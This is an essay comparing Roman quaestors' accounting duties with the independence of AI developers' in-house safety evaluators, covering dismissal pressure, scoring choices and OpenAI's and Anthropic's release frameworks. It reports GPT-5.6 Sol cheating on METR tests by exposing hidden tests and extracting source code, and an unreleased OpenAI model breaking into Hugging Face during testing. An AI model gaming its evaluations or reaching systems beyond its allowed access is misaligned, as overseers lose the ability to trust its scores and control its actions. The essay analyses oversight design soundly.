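# Roman quaestors and in-house AI evaluators: independence from a superior who can dismiss you

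## Quaestors, AI evaluators and the meaning of independence

A quaestor was the lowest regular elected magistrate of the Roman Republic and handled public money. Most quaestors spent their term under a more senior magistrate, usually the governor of a province, who gave them orders and could send them away. An internal evaluator works for a developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, and tests those models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The evaluator often reports the results to executives who want to release the models and sell access to them. Both quaestors and evaluators write records that may harm a superior who has some say over whether they keep their jobs. Auditors discuss this problem under the heading of independence, and their definitions fit both cases reasonably well.

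### The quaestor and his governor

The Republic ran an empire with few officials and replaced most of them every year. Citizens elected the magistrates. The Senate, a standing council of mostly former magistrates, directed public spending and decided where commanders went. A governor was a consul or praetor (the two senior annual offices), or a man whose command the Senate had extended after his year in office. He commanded the troops in his province and, far from Rome, had very little supervision.

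Each year two urban quaestors ran the Roman treasury, the *aerarium*, in the Temple of Saturn. They kept the keys, paid out what the Senate ordered, and examined the accounts (*rationes*) of returning officials, which recorded the public money received, spent and remaining. A provincial quaestor travelled out with a governor, looked after the funds the Senate had voted, paid the soldiers, bought supplies and wrote up the accounts that the urban quaestors would later examine. He also ranked second in the province and usually took command if the governor died or left early. The Senate supervised the urban quaestors, generally through the consuls, while the provincial quaestor answered to his governor. The question of dismissal therefore arises mainly in the provinces, where historians know of only one governor who dismissed his quaestor.

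Voters chose eight quaestors a year until the dictator Sulla raised the number to twenty in 81 BC, according to a 2020 review of Pina Polo and Díaz Fernández's *The quaestorship in the Roman Republic*, the first comprehensive history of the office. Some older accounts put the number before Sulla at nineteen. Sulla also set a minimum age of 30, made the post compulsory for anyone who wanted higher office, and gave each new quaestor a seat in the Senate. The typical quaestor of the late Republic was therefore a man of about thirty at the start of his political career, working beside someone much further along in his.

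A quaestor in principle served for one year, but many provincial quaestors stayed a year or two longer because Rome didn't elect enough of them to staff its growing number of provinces. Pina Polo and Díaz Fernández follow Jonathan Prag, who showed that these extensions roughly doubled the supply of quaestors without new elections. A quaestor could still lawfully go home when his regular term ended.

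Three other Roman institutions bear on the quaestor's position. Quaestors normally received their posts by random draw (*sortitio*), although a governor could sometimes ask for a particular man. Romans also held that serving together in office created a bond (*necessitudo*) that obliged quaestor and superior to be loyal to each other even after the term ended. A governor who unlawfully took money from the people he governed could face the extortion court, a standing jury court in Rome, where irregular accounts might help a prosecutor.

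### Safety evaluations and release decisions

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to behave dangerously, or whether its safeguards work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes in some detail how the developer of ChatGPT evaluates and handles the gravest risks. OpenAI sets thresholds in the three areas it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, if it could meaningfully help a person with only basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat.

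Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests with warning levels it has set in advance. If OpenAI wants more evidence, it can use slower methods, such as expert attempts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or outside assessments. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds, because refusals would hide what the model could do for a determined attacker.

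The results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. Leadership's final choice is the release decision, which settles whether to make the model available, to whom, and with which safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) also commits the company to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

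Until the summer of 2026, a single Preparedness team did much of OpenAI's assessment of catastrophic risks. The company then split up the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risk. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

Evaluators often answer to people who want the release, partly because outsiders lack access. The most informative tests need an unreleased model, sometimes in a version the developer would never release, and confidential detail about how it was trained. Few outsiders get either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer grants more access, it usually does so under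 a private contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The paper proposes that external auditors check developers' safety claims using non-public information, on the grounds that the public is right to distrust companies "checking their own homework".

Ordinary company structure accounts for much of the rest. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes a common way of dividing up risk management. The first line makes and sells the product and is responsible for its risks. The second line provides expertise and also monitors and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board instead of to management. Internal evaluators fit most naturally into the second line. They advise on safeguards, so they have to work close to the engineers, and they sit within a management structure headed by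 product leadership, the executives responsible for releasing and selling models, up to the chief executive. A firm that both builds and tests a product will tend to end up with this arrangement even if nobody intends to weaken the tests.

### What auditors mean by independence

In everyday speech, a "trustworthy" checker has several qualities, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets standards for in-house auditors, defines separately in its *Glossary Comparison* (2024). Independence is freedom from conditions that may impair the auditors' ability to do their work without bias. Objectivity is "an unbiased mental attitude". Competency means knowledge, skills and abilities. Integrity includes honesty and "the professional courage to act based on relevant facts".

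A person can lack one of these qualities and still have the others. A quaestor who adds badly will hand in wrong accounts even if his governor leaves him alone. An evaluator with a job for life may invent a result out of laziness, which is dishonest, or may have decided years ago that all such models are harmless, which is not objective. A frightened evaluator who still reports exactly what the tests showed is competent, honest and objective, but not independent, because independence depends on the post and not on the state of mind of the person who holds it. An older internal-audit rule, which *Standards Update Mapping new to old* reproduces, makes the same distinction, requiring the audit function to be independent and the individual auditors to be objective.

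The post of quaestor or AI evaluator can be considered independent if its conditions would not make an ordinary holder change a finding to suit the governor whose spending the accounts record or the developer whose model the evaluator tests. One unusually brave or timid holder does not determine whether the post is independent. Changing a finding includes falsifying a number, leaving the finding out, softening its wording, or not running the test that might have produced it.

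Regulators use these terms less consistently. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, treated independence itself as a state of mind when it rewrote its rules for company auditors in 2000. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US federal government for Congress, counts independence of mind as part of objectivity in its *Updating Government Auditing Standards*. What these bodies call independence "in fact" or "of mind" is therefore close to what the IIA calls objectivity. The regulators also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance, and this distinction matters more than the choice of words.

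The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* (2000) contains separate tests for independence in fact and independence in appearance. An auditor lacks independence in fact if direct evidence shows a biased state of mind. An auditor lacks independence in appearance if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts and circumstances would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially, so loose suspicion is not enough. The SEC included the second test because outsiders can seldom observe objectivity and have to base their confidence on the circumstances they can see. Its *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) still required both kinds of independence.

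The test of appearance is harder to apply to AI developers than to company accounts, because it assumes an outsider who knows the facts. The reasonable investor in the SEC's rule can look up who audits a listed company, and the rule required most such companies to disclose what other services they bought from their auditor. To judge a developer's evaluators, an outsider would need to know whom they report to, who sets their pay, and what happened to the last person who delivered bad news. Brundage and colleagues point out that the public rarely sees the contract terms even for outside assessors. With so little information, outsiders may think evaluators are more independent than they are, or less.

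GAO's *Independence*, a chapter of the US government auditing standards, is more specific. It sorts threats to independence into seven categories: self-interest, self-review (judging work that one did or helped to do), bias, familiarity, undue influence, taking part in management, and the structure of the organisation. Its examples of undue influence include a threat to replace an auditor over a disagreement about a report, and its examples of structural threats include placing auditors in the reporting line of the area they audit. Both descriptions fit many internal evaluators closely, though the standards do not bind AI developers. A threat does not automatically rule out independence under the standards. Auditors weigh threats singly and together, apply safeguards, and then ask whether a reasonable and informed third party would accept the threats that remain.

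### The argument from dismissal

The case against the independence of a dismissible subordinate has four premises:

1. An adverse finding costs the superior something.
2. The superior can dismiss the person who makes it.
3. Fear of dismissal changes findings.
4. Nothing else offsets that fear.

Therefore the person is not independent.

Each premise depends on facts about a particular office or company and could turn out false, but the premises would have to be checked in different ways.

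It is often easy to see whether an adverse finding would harm the superior. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must halt further development when a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Next Web reports that OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August 2026 after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached a threshold of that kind. A Roman governor with irregular accounts risked prosecution. But not every finding harms every superior. An honest governor gained from full accounts, which protected him against a later accuser, and a chief executive may prefer to hear about a dangerous flaw before a release rather than after it.

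Law, custom and contract determine a superior's power to dismiss, so in principle one can look it up. It is harder to decide what should count as part of that power. A superior who cannot or will not dismiss someone may still move them, cut their budget or break up their team, and GAO lists interference with assignment, pay and promotion alongside the threat of replacement. Having the power also differs from using it. If dismissals are very rare, that may mean that superiors tolerated bad news or that subordinates took care never to deliver any.

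That ambiguity is one reason the claim that fear changes findings is the hardest to establish. A softened finding looks much like an honest one. The claim is about ordinary people, so a single courageous quaestor does not refute it. But it could fail more generally if losing the post mattered little, as it would to someone whose term was nearly over, or if the work left little room for discretion. A column of figures has one correct sum, and an automated test has a warning level that somebody set beforehand. Even then, discretion tends to enter elsewhere. Somebody chooses the tests, and OpenAI says its decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

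The claim that nothing offsets the fear is the easiest of the four to refute, since one sufficient safeguard would disprove it. Possible safeguards include appointment by someone other than the superior, a legal bar on retaliation, a second copy of the record out of the superior's reach, and an outside reader who would notice a gap. GAO accepts election by the voters of the jurisdiction under audit as one possible safeguard for the head of an external government audit body. Roman voters did elect quaestors, though the provincials who paid the taxes had no vote. Deciding whether a safeguard is enough takes judgement as well as facts, because a protection that would reassure a senior official with other prospects may do little for someone in a first job.

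The argument needs less support if the conclusion is only that a person appears to lack independence. An informed outsider who sees a damaging finding, a superior with the power to dismiss and no working safeguard can reasonably withhold trust, even without proof that fear altered any finding. Showing that the person actually lacks independence requires evidence of how fear affected them. Refuting the argument would not prove that the person is independent, because dismissal is one threat among several. For example, a provincial quaestor whom no governor could dismiss would still have been writing the accounts of money he had helped to spend.

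## What is checked: account books and dangerous capabilities

A quaestor was his governor's paymaster and bookkeeper, not his auditor, although his accounts could help to convict the governor. The urban quaestors audited the accounts in Rome after his term. Cicero, in *The First Book of the Second Pleading Against Caius Verres*, describes a quaestor as guardian of both the money and the consul, and as a partner in all the consul's business, which few people would say of an auditor.

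A bookkeeper records transactions, and an auditor checks someone else's record against the evidence. An AI evaluator has no such record and has to estimate what people could do with a model that they have not yet tried to do. To mislead anyone, a bookkeeper has to falsify or omit an entry, and an auditor has to approve an account that should have been rejected, but an evaluator can mislead by running an easier test and reporting the result accurately.

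A letter of January 49 BC shows how closely a governor and his quaestor could work on the accounts, with neither auditing the other. Cicero had just governed Cilicia, in what is now southern Turkey, and his former quaestor, Mescinius Rufus, was unhappy with the accounts Cicero had submitted. Cicero replied that he had put his own clerk under Rufus's control, that Rufus had brought in his brother to help, and that Cicero had only read the accounts. He said that under the older custom he would have gone through them with Rufus before submitting them, as their official bond required.

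The letter also shows that Roman accounts required judgement as well as arithmetic. Cicero had apparently written off part of a debt to the state to spare the men who had guaranteed it. He had also left out a sum that Rufus had deposited in a temple on Cicero's orders, because other official documents already proved the deposit. Rufus wanted it recorded, and Cicero told him to add it to his own accounts.

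### The audit at the treasury

A complete set of accounts gave an opening balance and listed each receipt and payment separately. A victorious general added an inventory of plunder. From 59 BC the law also required copies to be kept in two cities of the province.

In outline, the audit went as follows:

1. The returning official submitted his accounts to the urban quaestors, addressing them by name.
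2. A treasury clerk copied the accounts.
3. The clerks looked for documents to support the entries and checked the arithmetic.
4. The urban quaestors approved or rejected the accounts.

Any remaining money had to go to the treasury or to the province's next administration. Historians have few direct descriptions of the procedure under the Republic. Callistratus, a jurist of the second or third century AD, describes a similar sequence (read the documents, check the calculations, hand over the remainder, sign off), and the Republic may have followed the same one.

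A strength of the design was that the auditors had not served in the province and no returning governor could dismiss them. But they worked in Rome, mostly from papers supplied by the official they were examining.

### Verres's three-line account

The accounts of Gaius Verres show what an audit of this kind could miss. In 84 BC Verres was quaestor to the consul Gnaeus Carbo, an opponent of Sulla in the civil war. He took public money to Carbo's army in northern Italy, then deserted and went over to Sulla. In 81 BC he submitted his accounts to the urban quaestors, Publius Lentulus and Lucius Triarius. Eleven years later Cicero, who was prosecuting Verres for his conduct as governor of Sicily, quoted them:

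- **Received:** 2,235,417 sesterces
- **Spent on soldiers' pay, grain, the consul's deputies, the acting quaestor and the headquarters staff:** 1,635,417 sesterces
- **Left at Ariminum:** 600,000 sesterces

Ariminum is modern Rimini. By the time Verres submitted the accounts, soldiers had captured and plundered the town.

The sum is correct, since 1,635,417 and 600,000 make 2,235,417. But a clerk who checks the arithmetic is testing only whether the money spent and the money left over add up to the money received. Verres could make sure they did by choosing a figure for the money spent and subtracting it from the money received. He could have written the same three lines whether he had stolen all of the 600,000 sesterces, 100,000 or none.

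To learn more, the clerks needed evidence from outside Verres's account. They could check the sum he said he had received against the treasury's records, because the treasury had paid it out. They could check the sum he said he had spent against receipts, if he supplied any, though he gave a single total for five kinds of spending. They could check the sum he said he had left at Ariminum only if somebody had counted the coins before the town fell.

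The remainder, 600,000, is also suspiciously round. Receipts and spending end in the same five digits, as they would if Verres had chosen that figure first and calculated the spending from it. But an honest quaestor who deposited a round sum and spent everything else would have left the same pattern.

Cicero was certain that Verres had stolen the money. He said that Carbo never touched it, that Sulla never saw it, that it never reached the treasury, and that people from Ariminum could testify to this. But he was the prosecutor, and he wrote this speech for a hearing that never took place because Verres went into exile first, so nobody had to answer the charge. Cicero also alleged that Verres had joined Sulla's party to get away with accounts like these, which implies that Lentulus and Triarius let them through. If so, the auditors failed even though Verres had no power over their jobs. Sulla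 ruled Rome by then, and the two junior magistrates may not have wanted to press one of his supporters.

Comparing two sets of account books could reveal discrepancies that checking the arithmetic would miss. Verres later served under Gnaeus Dolabella, the governor of Cilicia. *More on Public and Private Roman Accounting History* quotes Cicero's comparison of their entries, in which Verres recorded paying Dolabella 435,000 sesterces more than Dolabella recorded receiving. Each man's books might have balanced on their own.

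An entry could also give the correct amount and still conceal something. In another of the speeches against Verres, *In C. Verrem*, Cicero complains of a deduction of two fiftieths, or 4%, from money due to farmers, taken in the name of Verres's clerk. The figures would add up with the deduction included, but Cicero objects that no law or decree of the Senate allowed it.

Cicero joked about the same problem in *In Pisonem*, an attack on Lucius Piso, a former governor of Macedonia. According to Cicero, Piso's accounts were so learned that the treasury clerk who copied them scratched his head and murmured, "The count indeed is plain, the coin - is gone!" The scene is an insult and Cicero probably invented it, but the joke relied on listeners knowing that accounts could be neat even when money was missing.

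### Cato and the treasury clerks

The quality of the audit depended on the people who read the accounts, and the urban quaestors were often the least experienced people at the treasury. They took office on 5 December, which according to *The quaestorship in the Roman Republic* gave them a few weeks to learn the work from the treasury staff before the new consuls began on 1 January. The clerks served for years, and Plutarch writes in *Life of Cato the Younger* that the young quaestors needed so much teaching that the clerks were the real superiors.

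Cato, who became urban quaestor in 65 BC, was an exception. Before standing for the office, he read the laws governing it and questioned men who had held it. As quaestor, he corrected clerks who made mistakes and took action against those he thought dishonest. The clerks responded by seeking the support of the other quaestors. Cato expelled the chief clerk from the treasury for a breach of trust over an inheritance and brought a second clerk to trial for fraud.

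In the second case, Catulus, a censor and one of the most respected men in Rome, defended the clerk and begged for an acquittal when he saw that he was losing. The jury was one vote short of acquitting, so Catulus sent for Marcus Lollius, a colleague of Cato's who had missed the trial through illness. Lollius arrived on a litter after the hearing and cast the vote that acquitted the clerk. Cato refused to recognise the vote and would neither employ nor pay the clerk.

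Yakobson and Horstkotte (1997), in *"Yes, Quaestor." A Republican Politician Versus the Power of the Clerks*, conclude that quaestors could not dismiss these clerks arbitrarily, and that Cato in effect suspended the man for the rest of his own term. They compare the clerks to modern senior civil servants, who know the work and outlast the politicians. Such security could protect an honest clerk from a corrupt quaestor, though in this case the clerk may have been the dishonest one. We can't be sure, because Plutarch admired Cato and wrote well over a century later. *More on Public and Private Roman Accounting History* raises the possibility that Cato's purge was partly a cover for giving posts to clerks he favoured.

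If Plutarch is right, Cato changed the treasury a great deal. Earlier quaestors had accepted forged decrees to please people. Plutarch reports that Cato once refused to file a doubtful decree until the consuls came and swore that it was genuine. He also collected old debts, paid what the treasury owed, and made men whom Sulla had rewarded for political killings return the money. His colleagues found him a nuisance at first, but they came to find him useful because they could turn away powerful friends by saying that Cato would never agree.

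On Cato's last day in office, influential men pressed his colleague Marcellus into registering a cancelled debt. Plutarch writes that Cato went back, asked for the tablets and erased the entry while Marcellus stood by in silence. Marcellus had given way to friends, and no governor over him could send him home, so protection from dismissal would not have helped him much. He might have done better with some of Cato's stubbornness. Like the young quaestors, executives who have to act on AI evaluations depend on staff who understand the results better than they do, and few of them could redo the tests.

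### Forecasting harm

Either there were 600,000 sesterces at Ariminum or there were not, but an AI evaluator has to assess harm that has not happened, and often whether a model would make it easier for somebody else to cause that harm. Even a well-run test gives only indirect evidence of this.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, summarises some of its results as a "time horizon". It gives a model software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model should complete half the time. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a plausible range from 75 to 350 minutes. It used that figure, along with other evidence, to judge that the model added little risk of automating AI research or of copying itself and operating outside human control. If nothing goes wrong after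 a release, a forecast like that may have been right, or the model may have been dangerous but never used in a way that caused harm.

The calculation shows how many choices go into one number. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a model usually attempts each task about eight times and passes or fails each attempt. METR then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the estimated chance of success is

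*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Anyone who wants 80% reliability has to look at shorter tasks. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the same results support a headline of ten hours or of two and a half. According to a summary of METR's analysis, other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, or raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

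An evaluator who wants a reassuring result does not need to falsify anything. It may be enough to choose tasks the model handles badly, give it less time or fewer tools, or define the warning level so that the model falls below it.

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into a practice computer network, and decides that a 50% success rate should trigger a warning. The model succeeds in 12% of single attempts, so there is no warning. If the evaluators instead let it try ten times and count the set as a success when any attempt works, the result changes. Assuming the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%, so the model succeeds in about 72% of sets and triggers the warning. With five attempts per set the success rate would be 47%, and with six it would be 54%, so adding a sixth attempt would be enough to trigger the warning.

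Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. If the model always solved 12% of the networks and never solved the rest, it would still average 12% on single attempts, but its any-of-ten figure would also be 12%. Most real cases probably fall between 12% and 72%, though an attacker who learned from each failure might do better than 72%.

The number of attempts a model should get in a test depends on the danger being tested. A criminal probing a company's network can often try again easily and will know when an attempt has worked, so ten attempts may be a fair test. For a laboratory procedure that takes weeks and expensive materials, one attempt might be more realistic. Because both rules are defensible, an evaluator can easily pick one after seeing the results. Setting the rule beforehand removes that temptation, although somebody still has to choose it.

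Developers do report scores on rules of the second type. The software developer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program operates. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded in about 70% of single attempts would reach the same score.

### When the set-up changed the result

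The largest documented swing in a score comes from an outside test of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that Sol used trial submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in one case extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer.

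METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that this rule gave Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times as long and beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. Excluding them meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks. The usual rule makes sense for judging whether a model can do the work as intended, but someone worried about models that get around restrictions might find the cheating more alarming than a high score. METR said openly that the result depended on how it counted these attempts, in a post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve.

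The choice of tasks can also affect the result. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and excluding them makes little difference for most models. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, however, excluding them cut the 50% time horizon by 40%, according to the summary of METR's analysis.

Another case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. The test needs a harness, the software that controls a model's tools, its memory and how much of a long conversation it can access. In July 2026 OpenAI explained in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the usual harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning during play and cut off older parts of the conversation. OpenAI objected that its models keep their reasoning in ordinary use.

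ARC Prize, which runs the test, then tried GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlighted the 99.9%. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a way to compare all models on the same terms, and accepts that the other measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. It now publishes both scores.

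The amount of reasoning that testers allowed also changed the score. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% on the low setting and 62.7% on the maximum. With the other harness, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting.

ARC-AGI-3 does not test dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had good reason to want a high score on it. On a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, a developer eager to release a model would prefer a low score. The 17.5% and 99.9% scores were equally accurate, but a safety committee that saw only the lower one would have badly underestimated what the model could do. For dangerous abilities, the result from the strongest realistic set-up is usually more useful, because a determined attacker will look for that set-up.

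None of these cases shows an evaluator softening a result to please an employer. METR and ARC Prize are outside organisations, and both disclosed how much the set-up affected the results. An internal evaluator makes the same kinds of choices about set-up, but usually nobody outside the company can see what results other choices would have produced.

### Evaluators who grade their own safeguards

Self-review is a separate problem from pressure by a superior. People who helped build something tend to be poor judges of whether it works, even if their jobs are safe. They may want it to succeed, and may test it only against the problems they thought of when they designed it.

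Rome dealt fairly well with the problem of a provincial quaestor reviewing his own work by sending his accounts to other magistrates. Annual turnover helped, because the urban quaestors who examined the accounts were often not the ones who had paid out the money. Verres, for example, received his funds in 84 BC and accounted for them to the urban quaestors of 81.

At AI developers, the risk that evaluators will judge their own work depends on the type of test. An evaluator who measures what a model can do without its safeguards is mostly judging other people's work. An evaluator who advised on a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and then tests whether people can get past it, is judging their own advice. The second test often matters more for the decision to release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the three GPT-5.6 models as High risk in both cybersecurity and biology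 and chemistry. OpenAI released them on the basis that its safeguards, which the card calls "our most robust yet", reduced those risks sufficiently. The company built the safeguards, graded them and published the grade, although the same people need not have done all three.

One reason to involve builders in testing is that they know where a safeguard is likely to fail. A newcomer might spend weeks finding a weakness that its designer could point out in an afternoon. A developer can use that knowledge without letting the builders make the final judgment. The builders can list the weaknesses they know about and help set up the attacks, while colleagues who had no part in the design choose the tests, run them and write the finding. Those colleagues would still work for the same company, but they would not have to report that their own idea had failed.

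## Advice or veto: who can overrule the evaluator

A company can release a model even after its evaluators have accurately reported a dangerous flaw. How easily it can do so depends on the powers the evaluators' job gives them. A power to report lets them put a finding, in their own words, before the people who decide on the release. A power to delay lets them hold up the release until a condition is met, such as another round of tests or a written reply from the chief executive. A power to stop lets them block the release for as long as they object.

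A superior who can overrule a subordinate has less reason to dismiss them. Suppose that releasing a model now is worth 100 to an executive. Releasing it against a written warning carries an expected loss of 10, because the warning may come out later. Forcing out the evaluator carries a loss of 30 from legal trouble, resignations and missing expertise. If the evaluator can only report, the executive will release the model and accept the loss of 10. But if the evaluator can stop the release, the executive must either give up 100 or lose 30 by forcing the evaluator out, and will prefer the dismissal. A veto therefore gives an evaluator more influence but also gives the executive more reason to remove them, so it is of little use without some protection for the job.

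The numbers are invented, and changing one of them could reverse the result. If a court were likely to read the warning, releasing the model despite it might carry a penalty of 60 instead of 10. The executive would then have reason to remove, or at least pressure, even an evaluator who could only report. The executive would have to act before the evaluator wrote the warning down, because dismissing the evaluator afterwards would not remove the document.

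### Consuls, quaestors and the treasury keys

The Greek historian Polybius lived in Rome for many years in the second century BC. He wrote in *The Histories* that consuls on campaign could spend as much public money as they chose, and had with them a quaestor "entirely at their orders".

On this account the quaestor could neither delay nor stop a payment. He could argue with the consul beforehand and enter the payment in the accounts afterwards. A commander who wanted to buy grain from a friend at an inflated price could order the quaestor to pay despite his objections, and so did not have to remove him. That may be partly why dismissals were so rare.

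Polybius was describing consuls about a century before Cicero's time, and a praetor in a quiet province may have had less freedom. Polybius also allowed that Rome might change its institutions later. He wrote that a consul who seemed all-powerful in the field still needed the support of the Senate and the people, since his army depended on the Senate for grain, clothing and pay. The Senate could limit a commander by sending him less money, but the quaestor who looked after the money on campaign could not limit him at all.

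The urban quaestors were in a stronger position. According to Polybius, they could not pay out public money without a decree of the Senate, except to the consuls. Any other magistrate who wanted money for a road or a temple had to persuade the Senate first, and could not get around this by bullying a quaestor. The quaestors only had to check whether the Senate had approved the spending, which a junior official can answer firmly much more easily than whether the spending is a good idea.

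Even so, a powerful man could try to overrule them. Polybius writes that the state once needed money urgently, but the quaestors would not open the treasury because a law forbade it on that day. Scipio Africanus, the general who defeated Hannibal, said he would take the keys and open it himself, since he was the reason it was locked at all. He meant that his victories had filled it.

The law kept the treasury shut for the day, so the quaestors in this story could delay the spending, but they had no say in whether Rome would eventually spend the money. Scipio threatened to go ahead without them, not to dismiss them.

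The story can be read as evidence that consuls could not draw on the treasury freely, because a consul who could would not have needed to demand the keys. Some historians have taken it as evidence that they could, but it fits that view no better. The date is uncertain but may be 205 BC, when Scipio was consul for the first time.

Aulus Gellius, a Roman essayist of the second century AD, describes in *Noctes Atticae* how Scipio responded to a demand for the accounts of a war in which he had served as his brother's deputy. Scipio took out a roll, announced that it listed all the money and plunder, and tore it up in front of everyone. He thought it degrading for the man who had saved Rome to be asked for accounts. Few Romans had Scipio's standing, but a thirty-year-old quaestor with the law on his side might still have found it hard to refuse a famous general. A junior evaluator may find it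 just as hard to hold up a release that the company's founder has already promised to customers.

### Who decides at the AI companies

OpenAI's evaluators can report their results to the Safety Advisory Group, but the group can only advise, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendation. In 2025 OpenAI added a separate report on safeguards, which the group reads alongside the test results before it estimates how much risk remains. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the board's Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

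OpenAI's framework also sets consequences for some findings. OpenAI must halt development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold, and it can't release one that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An evaluator who reports that a model has crossed a threshold is a little like an urban quaestor who points out that there is no decree. Neither has to persuade a superior that caution is wise, because the rule is already written.

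The comparison fails because the two cases differ in who can change the rule. The Senate had authority over the quaestor and, in matters of public money, over most of the people who asked him for it. At OpenAI, the leaders who want the release also decide, subject to the board, whether the safeguards satisfy the rule.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because of the model's cyber abilities. Separately, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first of its models to meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and needed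 stronger safeguards before release. It later released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The finding delayed the release but did not prevent it, as the framework allows when safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were.

The Hugging Face break-in also shows that a veto over releases can come too late. The model that broke in had never been released, so an evaluator would have had no occasion to use even an absolute veto. Constantin adds that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made such monitoring compulsory when training its most capable models, though it requires roughly 20% more computing.

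OpenAI has changed its rules since the first version, from December 2023, under which its Preparedness team was to report regularly to the advisory group. That team has since been split up. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its chief executive and one other officer the last word in most cases. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The main steps are:

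1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report.
2. Other staff criticise the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about developing or releasing the models.
4. They send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who hold no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

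The board and the trust normally receive the decision after it is made. They have to approve it themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. The extra check is sensible because a competitor will usually have a similar model, so an executive could use the argument to excuse almost any bad finding. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the case relies heavily on that argument.

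The Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to having a veto. The officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or release models, so on a plain reading the officer could block a release by refusing to approve it. The policy contains no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. If the officer can stop a release, the earlier arithmetic applies to that post more than to any other in the company, and it matters a great deal who can remove the officer.

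Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they like, and at least one of the executives who can receive a report does not work under the officer. This lets an evaluator bypass a hostile superior. It helps less if the evaluator believes the executives followed the policy but still made a bad decision.

Anthropic's evaluations used to have more automatic consequences. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The February 2026 version dropped that general commitment. Anthropic argues that a developer that paused alone might leave the lead to less careful companies. If it is clearly ahead with a model that could automate AI research, it now promises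 to delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

Evaluators lost some leverage through this change. Under the old policy, a result above the threshold could force a pause, but now executives weigh it as one part of a larger argument. The change may also have made evaluators' jobs safer. When a single result can force a pause, everyone who wants the release has a reason to attack it, and a result that can move from 12% to 72% with a different rule on attempts is easy to attack. Evaluators have less to fear from reporting a finding that is only one consideration among many.

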